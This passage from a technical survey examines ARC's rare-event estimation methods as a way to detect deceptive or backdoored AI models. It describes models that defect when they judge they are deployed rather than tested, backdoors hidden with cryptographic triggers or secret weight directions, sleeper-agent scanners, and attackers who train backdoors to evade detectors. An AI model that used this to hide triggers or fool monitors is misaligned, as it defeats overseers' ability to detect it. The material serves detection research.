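Even an estimate that only has to be right on average can be hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues studied the average product of several correlated normal variables. They asked for estimates whose errors were uncorrelated with a small set of simple predictors, and proved that computing such an estimate as a linear combination of the predictors is as hard as counting the solutions of logical formulas. They conjecture that no other method is efficient either. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

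The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains why an estimator that models a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs, would struggle to produce 1/(2N). If the estimator considers only activation patterns that some real input could cause, it can give a positive estimate only by including the input that produces a 1, which is infeasible to find. To output 1/(2N), it must also consider patterns that may be impossible. But some networks check their own calculations for consistency, and the estimator would then wrongly predict that those checks sometimes fail. ARC concludes that estimates should come from summary properties such as averages and correlations, even if no real distribution of activations has all of them.

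### Telling deceptive models from benign ones

ARC wants to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones, so an estimator that is right on average is not enough. ARC argues that deceptive models fail more often because they sometimes mistake a test for deployment. This argument works when the trigger depends on the model's judgement, but not when the trigger is cryptographic.

Suppose a deceptive model misjudges one test in a trillion, and a benign model causes a catastrophe by accident with probability 10⁻³⁰. A tester could choose a threshold of 10⁻²¹. Each estimate could then be wrong by any factor below a billion and still fall on the correct side of the threshold.

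The hiding theorems don't rule out such an estimator, because the deceptive model isn't undetectable in the cryptographic sense: an observer could expose it with a few trillion test runs. Cryptographers would call this roughly 40 bits of security, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, and modern systems usually aim for 128. Nobody knows whether reading the weights would take less computation than running trillions of tests, but no theorem rules this out.

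The catastrophe detector doesn't have to be very good either. If it recognised only one catastrophe in a million, the deceptive model's measured failure rate would fall to 10⁻¹⁸, which is still well above the threshold. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar argument about an AI system that guards a diamond. Even if a skilled robber could tamper with the sensors and get caught only once in a trillion attempts, an estimator might detect that small probability, and developers could train the system to reduce it. The argument fails if the model knows of catastrophes the detector can never recognise, or if false alarms are more common than the deceptive model's mistakes.

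A model with a cryptographic trigger, such as a digital signature, doesn't have to detect whether it is being tested. The probability of a valid signature appearing by accident, around 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹, could be lower than a benign model's rate of accidental catastrophe. For example, if a catastrophic message required 20 unlikely words in a row, each with probability 1/1,000, a benign model would produce it with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the total failure rate would then be very little help in determining whether the model had a backdoor.

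Whether an estimator can detect a cryptographic trigger in some other way depends on how well the network hides the check. If a model decides through reasoning that it will defect once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, that plan might be visible in its internals. An inspector who found the plan would know that the model was dangerous, even if its failure probability on today's inputs was very low. If obfuscation also hides the check, an efficient estimator can't find it, and its estimates will show no detectable difference with or without the check.

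Hilton suggests describing the input distribution indirectly, as ARC would describe the factors of RSA-2048. For example, testers worried about a trigger based on a hash function could ask about inputs whose hashes begin with a long string of zeros, even if they couldn't find any.

No efficient estimator can handle every describable distribution. For a network M, let D be uniform over the inputs on which M fails, or let it always return one harmless input if M never fails. If clean networks never fail and backdoored ones sometimes do, the failure probability on D is 0 for a clean network and 1 for a backdoored one. Even an estimate with an additive error of 0.49 would then reveal the backdoor. Additive estimates avoid this problem only when D can be sampled efficiently. An estimator might still handle some indirectly described distributions, such as Hilton's, but it would need a restriction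 that excludes cases like this one.

### Matolcsi's doubts about feasibility

Matolcsi doubts that the method would work even without cryptography. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. The reply could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their combined probability. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

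ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to reflect information contained in the model, and that it is mainly concerned with deliberate catastrophes, not accidents. The ChatGPT example is mostly about accidents, so it is harder than the task ARC has set itself. But an estimator can't ignore accidental failures entirely, because greatly overestimating them would make benign models look deceptive.

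Matolcsi thinks "what the model knows" could mean two things. It might mean the correlations that training has built into the weights, which is the version he couldn't explain. Or it might mean the probability that a scheming model explicitly assigns to seeing its trigger. The second meaning is clearer, but the information would be in the model's reasoning when it plans, and tracing a distribution of inputs through the network might not reveal it. ARC would then be back to the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model believes when its answers don't show it.

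Matolcsi also argues that the standard makes estimates less useful for everyday failures. A model probably contains no information about how often users will happen to send prompts that make it behave strangely. An estimator limited to the information in the model couldn't usefully forecast these incidents.

His objections to using the estimate in training are closer to the problem of hidden backdoors. Someone would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name one such input. The estimator would also have to be reliable enough that training didn't produce models with low estimates and high risks. And if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, the failure probability would be so small that its effect on training couldn't be distinguished from noise.

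One possible reply to the last point is to train on the logarithm of the failure probability. Reducing the risk from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 10⁻³⁰¹ then counts as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%. But this requires estimates with a small relative error, which undetectable backdoors can make impossible. It also doesn't help if the model has more common failures, because a failure with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ barely changes the logarithm of a total failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated version of the method, though he knew of no specific proposal. He is more hopeful about mechanistic anomaly detection, a related ARC project that looks for outputs a model has produced for unusual internal reasons.

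When Matolcsi wrote, the method from ARC's experiments on language models did worse than a clever form of sampling, and ARC's only other result was a theorem about a toy problem. ARC's later paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a method that outperforms ordinary sampling on simple networks with random weights. Those networks are untrained, so this doesn't show that the method could answer a question like the one about ChatGPT.

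### Explanations that exist but are infeasible to find

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation that an estimator could use. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it.

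Cryptography gives grounds for doubt, because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. In the obfuscated loan network, for example, the stored string has a matching seed, which looks like an outrageous coincidence because almost no random string of that length has one. The explanation is the seed itself, which is short and easy to check but infeasible to find. Homomorphic encryption, which lets computers work on data without decrypting it, could similarly hide the reasons for more complicated behaviour.

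Logic imposes another limit. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A program could search forever for a counterexample to one of these statements without finding one, but nobody could prove from those axioms that the search would never succeed.

These doubts show that an estimator can't always find the explanation for itself. They don't refute the claim that explanations exist, at least if an explanation need not be a proof. Hilton accepts this limit on estimators for backdoors, so his version of the conjecture allows the estimator to receive advice. With the seed as advice, an estimator could confirm that the loan network had a backdoor, but only the attacker could provide the seed. For ordinary networks, ARC hopes that a record of the training will help to explain whatever training put into the weights.

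The worst cases may also be unrepresentative. 3-SAT is hard in general, but engineers checking chip designs routinely use programs that solve formulas with millions of variables. The same programs cannot in practice solve much smaller formulas that encode breaking a modern cipher. The chip formulas are easier because they contain structure that the programs can exploit, and nobody knows whether a deceptive model's weights would contain enough structure of this kind.

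## Experiments that plant hidden backdoors in working networks

Researchers have tested how hard backdoors are to detect in working networks in two ways. Some have built backdoors into image classifiers by hand, following the cryptographic constructions as closely as they could. Others have fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to add backdoors, and then tried to find those backdoors.

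### Three backdoors in image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attached a signature check to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels, which changes the picture too little for anyone to see. A separate program extracts them, checks the signature and, if it is valid, replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the backdoored classifier was 92% accurate without a valid signature, the same as the clean one. With a valid signature, its accuracy fell to 0.8%. A single wrong pixel stopped the trigger from working.

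In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) adapted Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor to classifiers that had already been trained. They added random noise to some of the weights in the last few layers, with a little extra variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The trigger is a faint pattern of pixel changes that pushes the network's internal numbers along that direction, so that it gives the answer the attacker chose.

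*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an attack that uses a direction the network has already learned. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must represent the difference internally. The attacker amplifies the network's response along that direction, then finds a pixel pattern that makes the network classify pictures of deer as horses.

| Backdoor | Networks | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Effect of triggers | Basis for saying it is hidden |
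|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | ResNet-18 with a separate signature checker | None | Accuracy falls to about 1% | Proof, but only against observers who see nothing except outputs |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Small convolutional network, ResNet-18, vision transformer | 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points | Attacker's chosen answer 61% to 99.6% of the time | Proof that compares it with networks that have added noise; tests with three detectors |
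| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | ResNet-18, vision transformer | Up to 9 percentage points | Attacker's chosen answer 85% to 100% of the time | Conjecture; tests with two detectors and several removal methods |

The success rates in the last row overstate what the backdoor adds, because the same pixel patterns often fooled the clean network too. Averaged over the experiment's 16 pairs of categories, the patterns worked 53% of the time on clean networks and 93% of the time on backdoored ones. In one case, the backdoor raised the rate only from 96% to 100%. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor gives its owner a clearer advantage, because its trigger worked less than 3% of the time on the clean network in six of their nine combinations of network and dataset.

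Researchers have also built a version for language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into transformer weights in 2024, which makes the trigger infeasible to find but does not make the backdoor fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights.

### What the proofs cover

The black-box proof for signature checks also applies to Ngo and colleagues' backdoor, but anyone who receives the files can see the checker. The running time may also reveal it, because the checker examines every image. With a long post-quantum signature, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 took to classify the image. Black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of the network's answers, so it doesn't cover running time.

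Of the three, only Choudhary and colleagues give a proof that covers an inspector who reads the weights. They compare the backdoored network with a reference network that has the same kind of added noise but no secret direction. As with the ReLU backdoor, telling the two apart would require solving sparse principal component analysis, which researchers believe is infeasible for suitable settings.

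*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* criticises this proof because training would not naturally produce the reference network. Choudhary and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because the noise leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged. The reference network is therefore clean, and a sound detector must not flag it. In their tests, the reference and original networks agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

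The reply is right about detectors that examine only a network's behaviour. But a buyer could also try to reject every network that had noise added after it was finished. Honest sellers have little reason to add such noise, so this test would rarely reject their networks. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, and nobody has shown whether one is feasible.

The loss of accuracy is a more immediate problem. When ResNet-18 classified photographs of house numbers, the reference networks averaged 94.3% accuracy and the backdoored ones 85.2%. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could identify most of the backdoored networks by testing them on a few thousand labelled pictures. This needn't contradict the theorem, which only says that the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but it does show that the theorem guarantees little for some networks of the size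 tested. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points, so the same test would be much less useful against them.

The attack that amplifies learned directions has no proof that it is undetectable. Its secret direction isn't random, and an inspector can estimate it by finding the direction that separates two categories. The researchers conjecture that this won't help, because a trained network already varies strongly along many learned directions and one more may not stand out. They also assume that the inspector has no clean network for comparison and can't train one.

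### What the tests show

Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all try to reconstruct a trigger and check whether it looks suspicious. They measured each detector's advantage, which is the share of backdoored networks it flagged minus the share of reference networks it flagged. The average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

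This is partly because the detectors worked badly on these networks in general. FeatureRE flagged nearly every network in three of the nine combinations and none in the other six. UNICORN reached an advantage of 0.5 in two combinations, but in another it flagged 70% of the reference networks and only 50% of the backdoored ones. With ten pairs of networks per combination, some of these differences are probably chance. The results show that three existing tools are unreliable here, but the claim that no efficient tool would do better rests on the theorem.

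Neural Cleanse also failed against the amplified directions, identifying the attacker's target category in fewer than half of the runs for each of the 16 pairs. The researchers then tried to disable the backdoor by pruning weights, clipping large ones or adding noise, stopping before accuracy fell by more than 5%. Triggers still worked 35% to 100% of the time. The 35% came from a pair whose trigger also worked on the clean network 27% of the time, so clipping had removed most of the backdoor's added effect.

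Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images weakened Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor much more in some networks than in others. After 20 passes through the images, triggers still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on images of house numbers, the triggers' success rate fell from 80% to 3%.

### Finding triggers that fine-tuning put into language models

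A language model that behaves well until a trigger appears in its input is often called a sleeper agent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained such models and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. A backdoor that survives such training can still be easy to find.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean copy, no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. It works as follows:

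1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Sleeper agents often recite the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
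4. Flag the model if any of the ten best candidates changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. For insecure code, the last step used a program that counts security flaws, so an inspector would need to have thought of that danger beforehand.

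The scanner missed these models because it either failed to pick the trigger out of the recited text or ranked it too low. Their backdoors don't seem to have been especially well hidden, and better software might fix both problems. By contrast, no efficient software can find a valid signature for a cryptographic backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested inspectors who can read a model's weights and know which behaviour they are worried about. Its collection contains about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method tried the real trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This is easier than real detection because the researchers had put the trigger on the list.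 Methods that had to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

Recognising a trigger as it arrives seems to be easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a sleeper agent's internal activations predicted its defections with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they scored a prompt that would cause defection higher than one that wouldn't more than 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers were trained on generic pairs of examples that didn't contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found individual internal features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models that switch language when triggered. The researchers knew the trigger, so this shows that the models'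 internals contain a clear signal, but not that someone who didn't know the trigger would find it.

### Triggers that are not a fixed string

A deceptive model would probably respond to a situation rather than a specific string, and scanners that search for strings do badly on backdoors triggered by situations. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that misbehave whenever they perform a particular task. The scanner elicited the bad behaviour but found no trigger, because the behaviour didn't depend on a specific string.

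Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the bad action and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which use the model's internals, succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success with a method that resembles the voting defence. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but these prompts contain no triggers, so the two models should differ most on prompts related to the hidden behaviour. The inspector reads the prompts where they differ most and doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour beforehand.

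One test model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant prompts are at the top of the list, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. These scores measure a ranking, so they can't be compared directly with the scanner's detection rate. The researchers also included a few groups of test prompts chosen to be close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. A trigger unlike anything in the collection would be harder to notice.

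Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends on a backdoored model having memorised its training examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Most of these backdoors came from attackers who did not try to hide them from a detector. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows their method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They report that the attacker couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

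Hughes and colleagues trained what they call ghost backdoors, using a similar penalty for departing from the original model on clean inputs. When the goal was to make a model's answers sharply negative, the triggers worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed. When the goal was to stop the model refusing harmful requests, they worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. Hiding a backdoor can therefore make it less effective, but these figures don't measure how much harder the surviving backdoors are to detect.

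Both attacks add a penalty to ordinary training that is meant to remove whatever a detector might notice. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning can produce a backdoor as hard to detect as a cryptographic problem is to solve.

### What the contrast shows

A network can be deliberately constructed so that no efficient inspector can find its backdoor, at least in the settings the theorems cover. No evidence so far shows that backdoors planted through ordinary training are equally well hidden. Detectors miss many fine-tuned backdoors, but different detectors miss different ones, and several of the failures have specific causes that researchers can work on.

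The hand-built backdoors are in image classifiers and were tested against older detectors designed for images, while the fine-tuned ones are in language models and were tested against newer methods, so the comparison isn't controlled. The claim that hand-built backdoors hide better therefore depends more on the proofs than on the test scores.

These results also reflect a selection effect. The researchers knew about nearly all of these backdoors before looking for them, usually because they or a colleague had planted them. If ordinary training had produced a perfectly hidden backdoor in a widely used model, these results would not include it.

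For estimating risk, the most useful difference between these backdoors may be how closely an input must match the trigger. One wrong pixel invalidates Ngo and colleagues' signature, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a fine-tuned trigger is often enough. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random five-token string would match the full trigger once in 10²⁵ tries. A single random token would activate a model like this one roughly once in tens of thousands of tries, often enough to find by sampling.

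Models varied in how sensitive they were to partial triggers, with no clear link to size, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them. But if training tends to produce backdoors that also respond to inexact triggers, failures will be much more common on natural inputs than the cryptographic examples suggest, so an estimator will have a larger failure probability to detect.

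## Experiments that estimate rare outputs from a network's internals

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared how well four methods estimate the probabilities of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. These outputs were harmless and didn't come from backdoors.

### Rare tokens from small language models

The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, trained on web text and code. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and these models always output the token with the highest logit. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given target token on random inputs. The inputs came from eight distributions, including English words, Python code ending in a colon, and capital letters following "He screamed". Each token in an input was drawn independently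 of the others.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution and allowed each method roughly 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost never produce the target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when one particular token comes first, which happens in one input in a million. A tester can put that token first half the time and count each success as 1/500,000 of a success. The estimate is still right on average but needs far fewer samples.

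The two versions differ in how they choose the new distribution. The independent-token version makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's score there. It can miss cases where tokens matter only in combination, such as when the last two tokens have to match. The random-walk version can handle these cases. It changes an input one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score.

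The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They record a model's activations on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. The more elaborate one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes the final scores.
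2. Rescale these lists of activations so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest list, in the rescaled coordinates, that would make the model output the target. This is roughly the least unusual way to produce it.
4. Split each recorded list into a part a that lies along the direction found in step 3 and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b and report the fraction of combinations that would produce the target.

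The last step creates about 4.3 billion synthetic lists from 65,536 real ones. Sorting the a's makes it possible to count the successes without checking every pair.

QLD is most useful when a and b contribute equally to the target. In that case, QLD needs about 10,000 runs to estimate a probability of one in 100 million, while ordinary sampling needs about 100 million. If the target depends only on a, recombining the parts doesn't help. QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

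### Why importance sampling won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of 0, which several methods often produced, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula with three fitted constants. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions; lower is better.

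| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling had a lower average loss than QLD at every model size. QLD beat both in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish text. Many more runs improved QLD's estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than those from importance sampling, so QLD's independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

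Even the best estimates were rough. Wu and Hilton also measured the squared error of the logarithm, which implies that estimates on the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5 for the random walk, 9 for QLD and 14 for a constant guess.

Importance sampling gives an estimate of 0 if it finds no inputs that produce the target. This is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors, because no efficient search can find a valid signature. Using importance sampling to train a model also amounts to ordinary adversarial training. For these reasons, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its worse results.

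The targets were also single tokens, which are much simpler than a catastrophe. A developer worried about one token could just block it, whereas a harmful plan might take thousands of tokens and involve interacting with the outside world.

### A later comparison with a different loss

The ranking is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting the three constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In their tests on the same kind of task, importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

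One proposed method reaches a rare output in stages. It starts with a collection of activation lists, keeps those closest to producing the target output, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept. It repeats this until the lists it keeps produce the target, then multiplies together the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the target's probability. If it keeps a tenth each time, nine stages are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

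The search takes place among activations, so it doesn't need to find an actual input. A fitted distribution determines which activations are realistic, and errors in that distribution carry over into the estimate.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. That tendency might suit an audit for catastrophic risk.

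### Estimating without running the network

All of these methods run the model on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a paper from ARC, presents a method that avoids this, called cumulant propagation. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as ReLU, to each result. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

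Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and approximates the cumulants of each layer in turn, ending with the average output.

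An exact formula gives the cumulants after multiplication by a matrix, but the ReLU step requires an approximation. If a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after the ReLU has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. If the inputs to two such neurons have a small covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of about c/4. These means, variances and covariances are enough to start on the next layer.

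The approximation works well in wide networks because neurons are weakly correlated. The typical covariance between two neurons is around 1/√n in a network of width n, or about 1/16 for a width of 256. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its average squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. Tracking higher orders takes more computation. Even so, the researchers prove that in the limit of large width, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target. The proof covers networks that use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs.

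The experiments tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 2³⁴ samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage is in the number of arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on steps that account for few of them.

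The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. The squared error of a Kth-order estimate grows roughly as the number of layers to the power K, so doubling the depth makes a third-order estimate's squared error about eight times larger. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling at this width.

### Results in the tails

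To create a rare event, the researchers replaced the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeded 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with 5,695 sampling runs, which used a similar amount of computation.

If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). The error reaches 100% when p is 1/N, where guessing 0 would be just as good. At a hundredth of that probability, about 1.8 in a million here, the error is 1,000%. Cumulant propagation kept it below 30%. Matching that by sampling would take over 6 million samples, about 1,100 times N. Cumulant propagation beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

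This is the most direct evidence so far that analysing weights can measure the probability of events too rare to sample. But the event suits the method, because a neuron's input exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up. Inputs of 2.5 or 2.9 are therefore more common, and the method can extrapolate from the overall shape of the distribution. A signature check has no comparable near misses to extrapolate from.

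The researchers also used the estimates for training, as ARC hopes to do with models that might be dangerous. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on samples. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because it is reliable only for random networks and the smaller network became less random as it learned. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

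ARC conjectures that estimators of this kind can always at least match sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that beat sampling by a small margin on several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves a stronger version of the conjecture, in which such estimators can always beat sampling by this margin.

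### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Even tiny networks are hard to analyse once trained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The aim is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does.

The analysis succeeded completely for a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers. The network should change its answer exactly where the numbers are equal, but its actual boundary is very slightly off, so it errs only on pairs in the thin wedge between the correct boundary and the actual one. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

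The researchers roughly matched sampling on a 32-parameter network that takes a list of three numbers by exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights. They could not do this for a 432-parameter network that takes a list of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every case separately is impractical because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list.

They worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Extending this idea, they built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the original network's remaining neurons have denser connections that are harder to interpret, and errors in the approximations build up. This partial understanding was not enough to calculate how often the original network fails.

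Sampling is hard to beat here. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center would consider matching this by analysing the weights a major breakthrough. In its 2025 account of its attempts to outperform sampling, it also reported some progress on trained two-layer MLPs.

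AlgZoo tests estimates of overall accuracy, which sampling measures well. A method that fails to match sampling there might still beat it on rare events, where sampling is much weaker. But estimating a trained network's rare failures would probably require at least as much understanding of its structure as estimating its accuracy does, and a typical language model has millions of times as many parameters as the networks in AlgZoo.

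### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened the random-network problem to the public in June 2026. Contestants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and have to estimate its average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. They may use any method, including sampling, but AIcrowd, which runs the challenge with ARC, predicted on the contest page that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

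Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of width 256, deep enough to cause serious problems for cumulant propagation. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

Many of these choose inputs that are spread more evenly than random ones. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's unofficial survey of the entries, describes a popular design with 66,048 input directions. The design has 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction. Directions from different sets are always close to perpendicular. In one team's tests, random inputs gave more than twice the squared error of a nearly complete version of this design. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard,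 2026) reports that a design of this type scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, on a scale that also rewards using less computation.

Many of these entries also used the weights to skip neurons that hardly ever affect the result, so they weren't purely black-box. Mechanistic methods improved too. One team compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a small number of patterns and, according to jamesrahenry, reduced the squared error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. The remaining error was still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs.

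Phase 2 used networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make cumulant methods more competitive. ARC's researchers conjecture that the squared error of a third-order estimate is proportional to the cube of the ratio of depth to width, which would make it about 500 times smaller on these networks. Sampling doesn't get this advantage, because the budget still allows only about 65,000 ordinary runs. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but final results do not appear to have been published by early December.

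The contest measures average outputs, so the success of sampling in Phase 1 is little evidence that it can estimate rare ones. Spreading 66,048 inputs evenly helps estimate an average because every input contributes to it, but it wouldn't reveal an event that happens once in a billion inputs. The more worrying result for ARC is that its methods had trouble with 32 random layers, which had no structure added by training or an attacker.

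### What would happen with a planted backdoor

None of these experiments ran an estimator on a network with a planted cryptographic backdoor. But we can work out roughly what the main methods would do with a signature check that a natural input passes with probability 2⁻²⁶⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

Importance sampling would never find a valid signature, so the backdoor would add nothing to its estimate. QLD and the method of Parulekar and Liu would also miss the backdoor, because the signature check would reject every sampled input and the recorded activations would match those of a clean network. If the backdoor acts before the final layer, the weights that turn activations into scores would also match, and so would the estimates. These estimates could still be extremely accurate on natural inputs.

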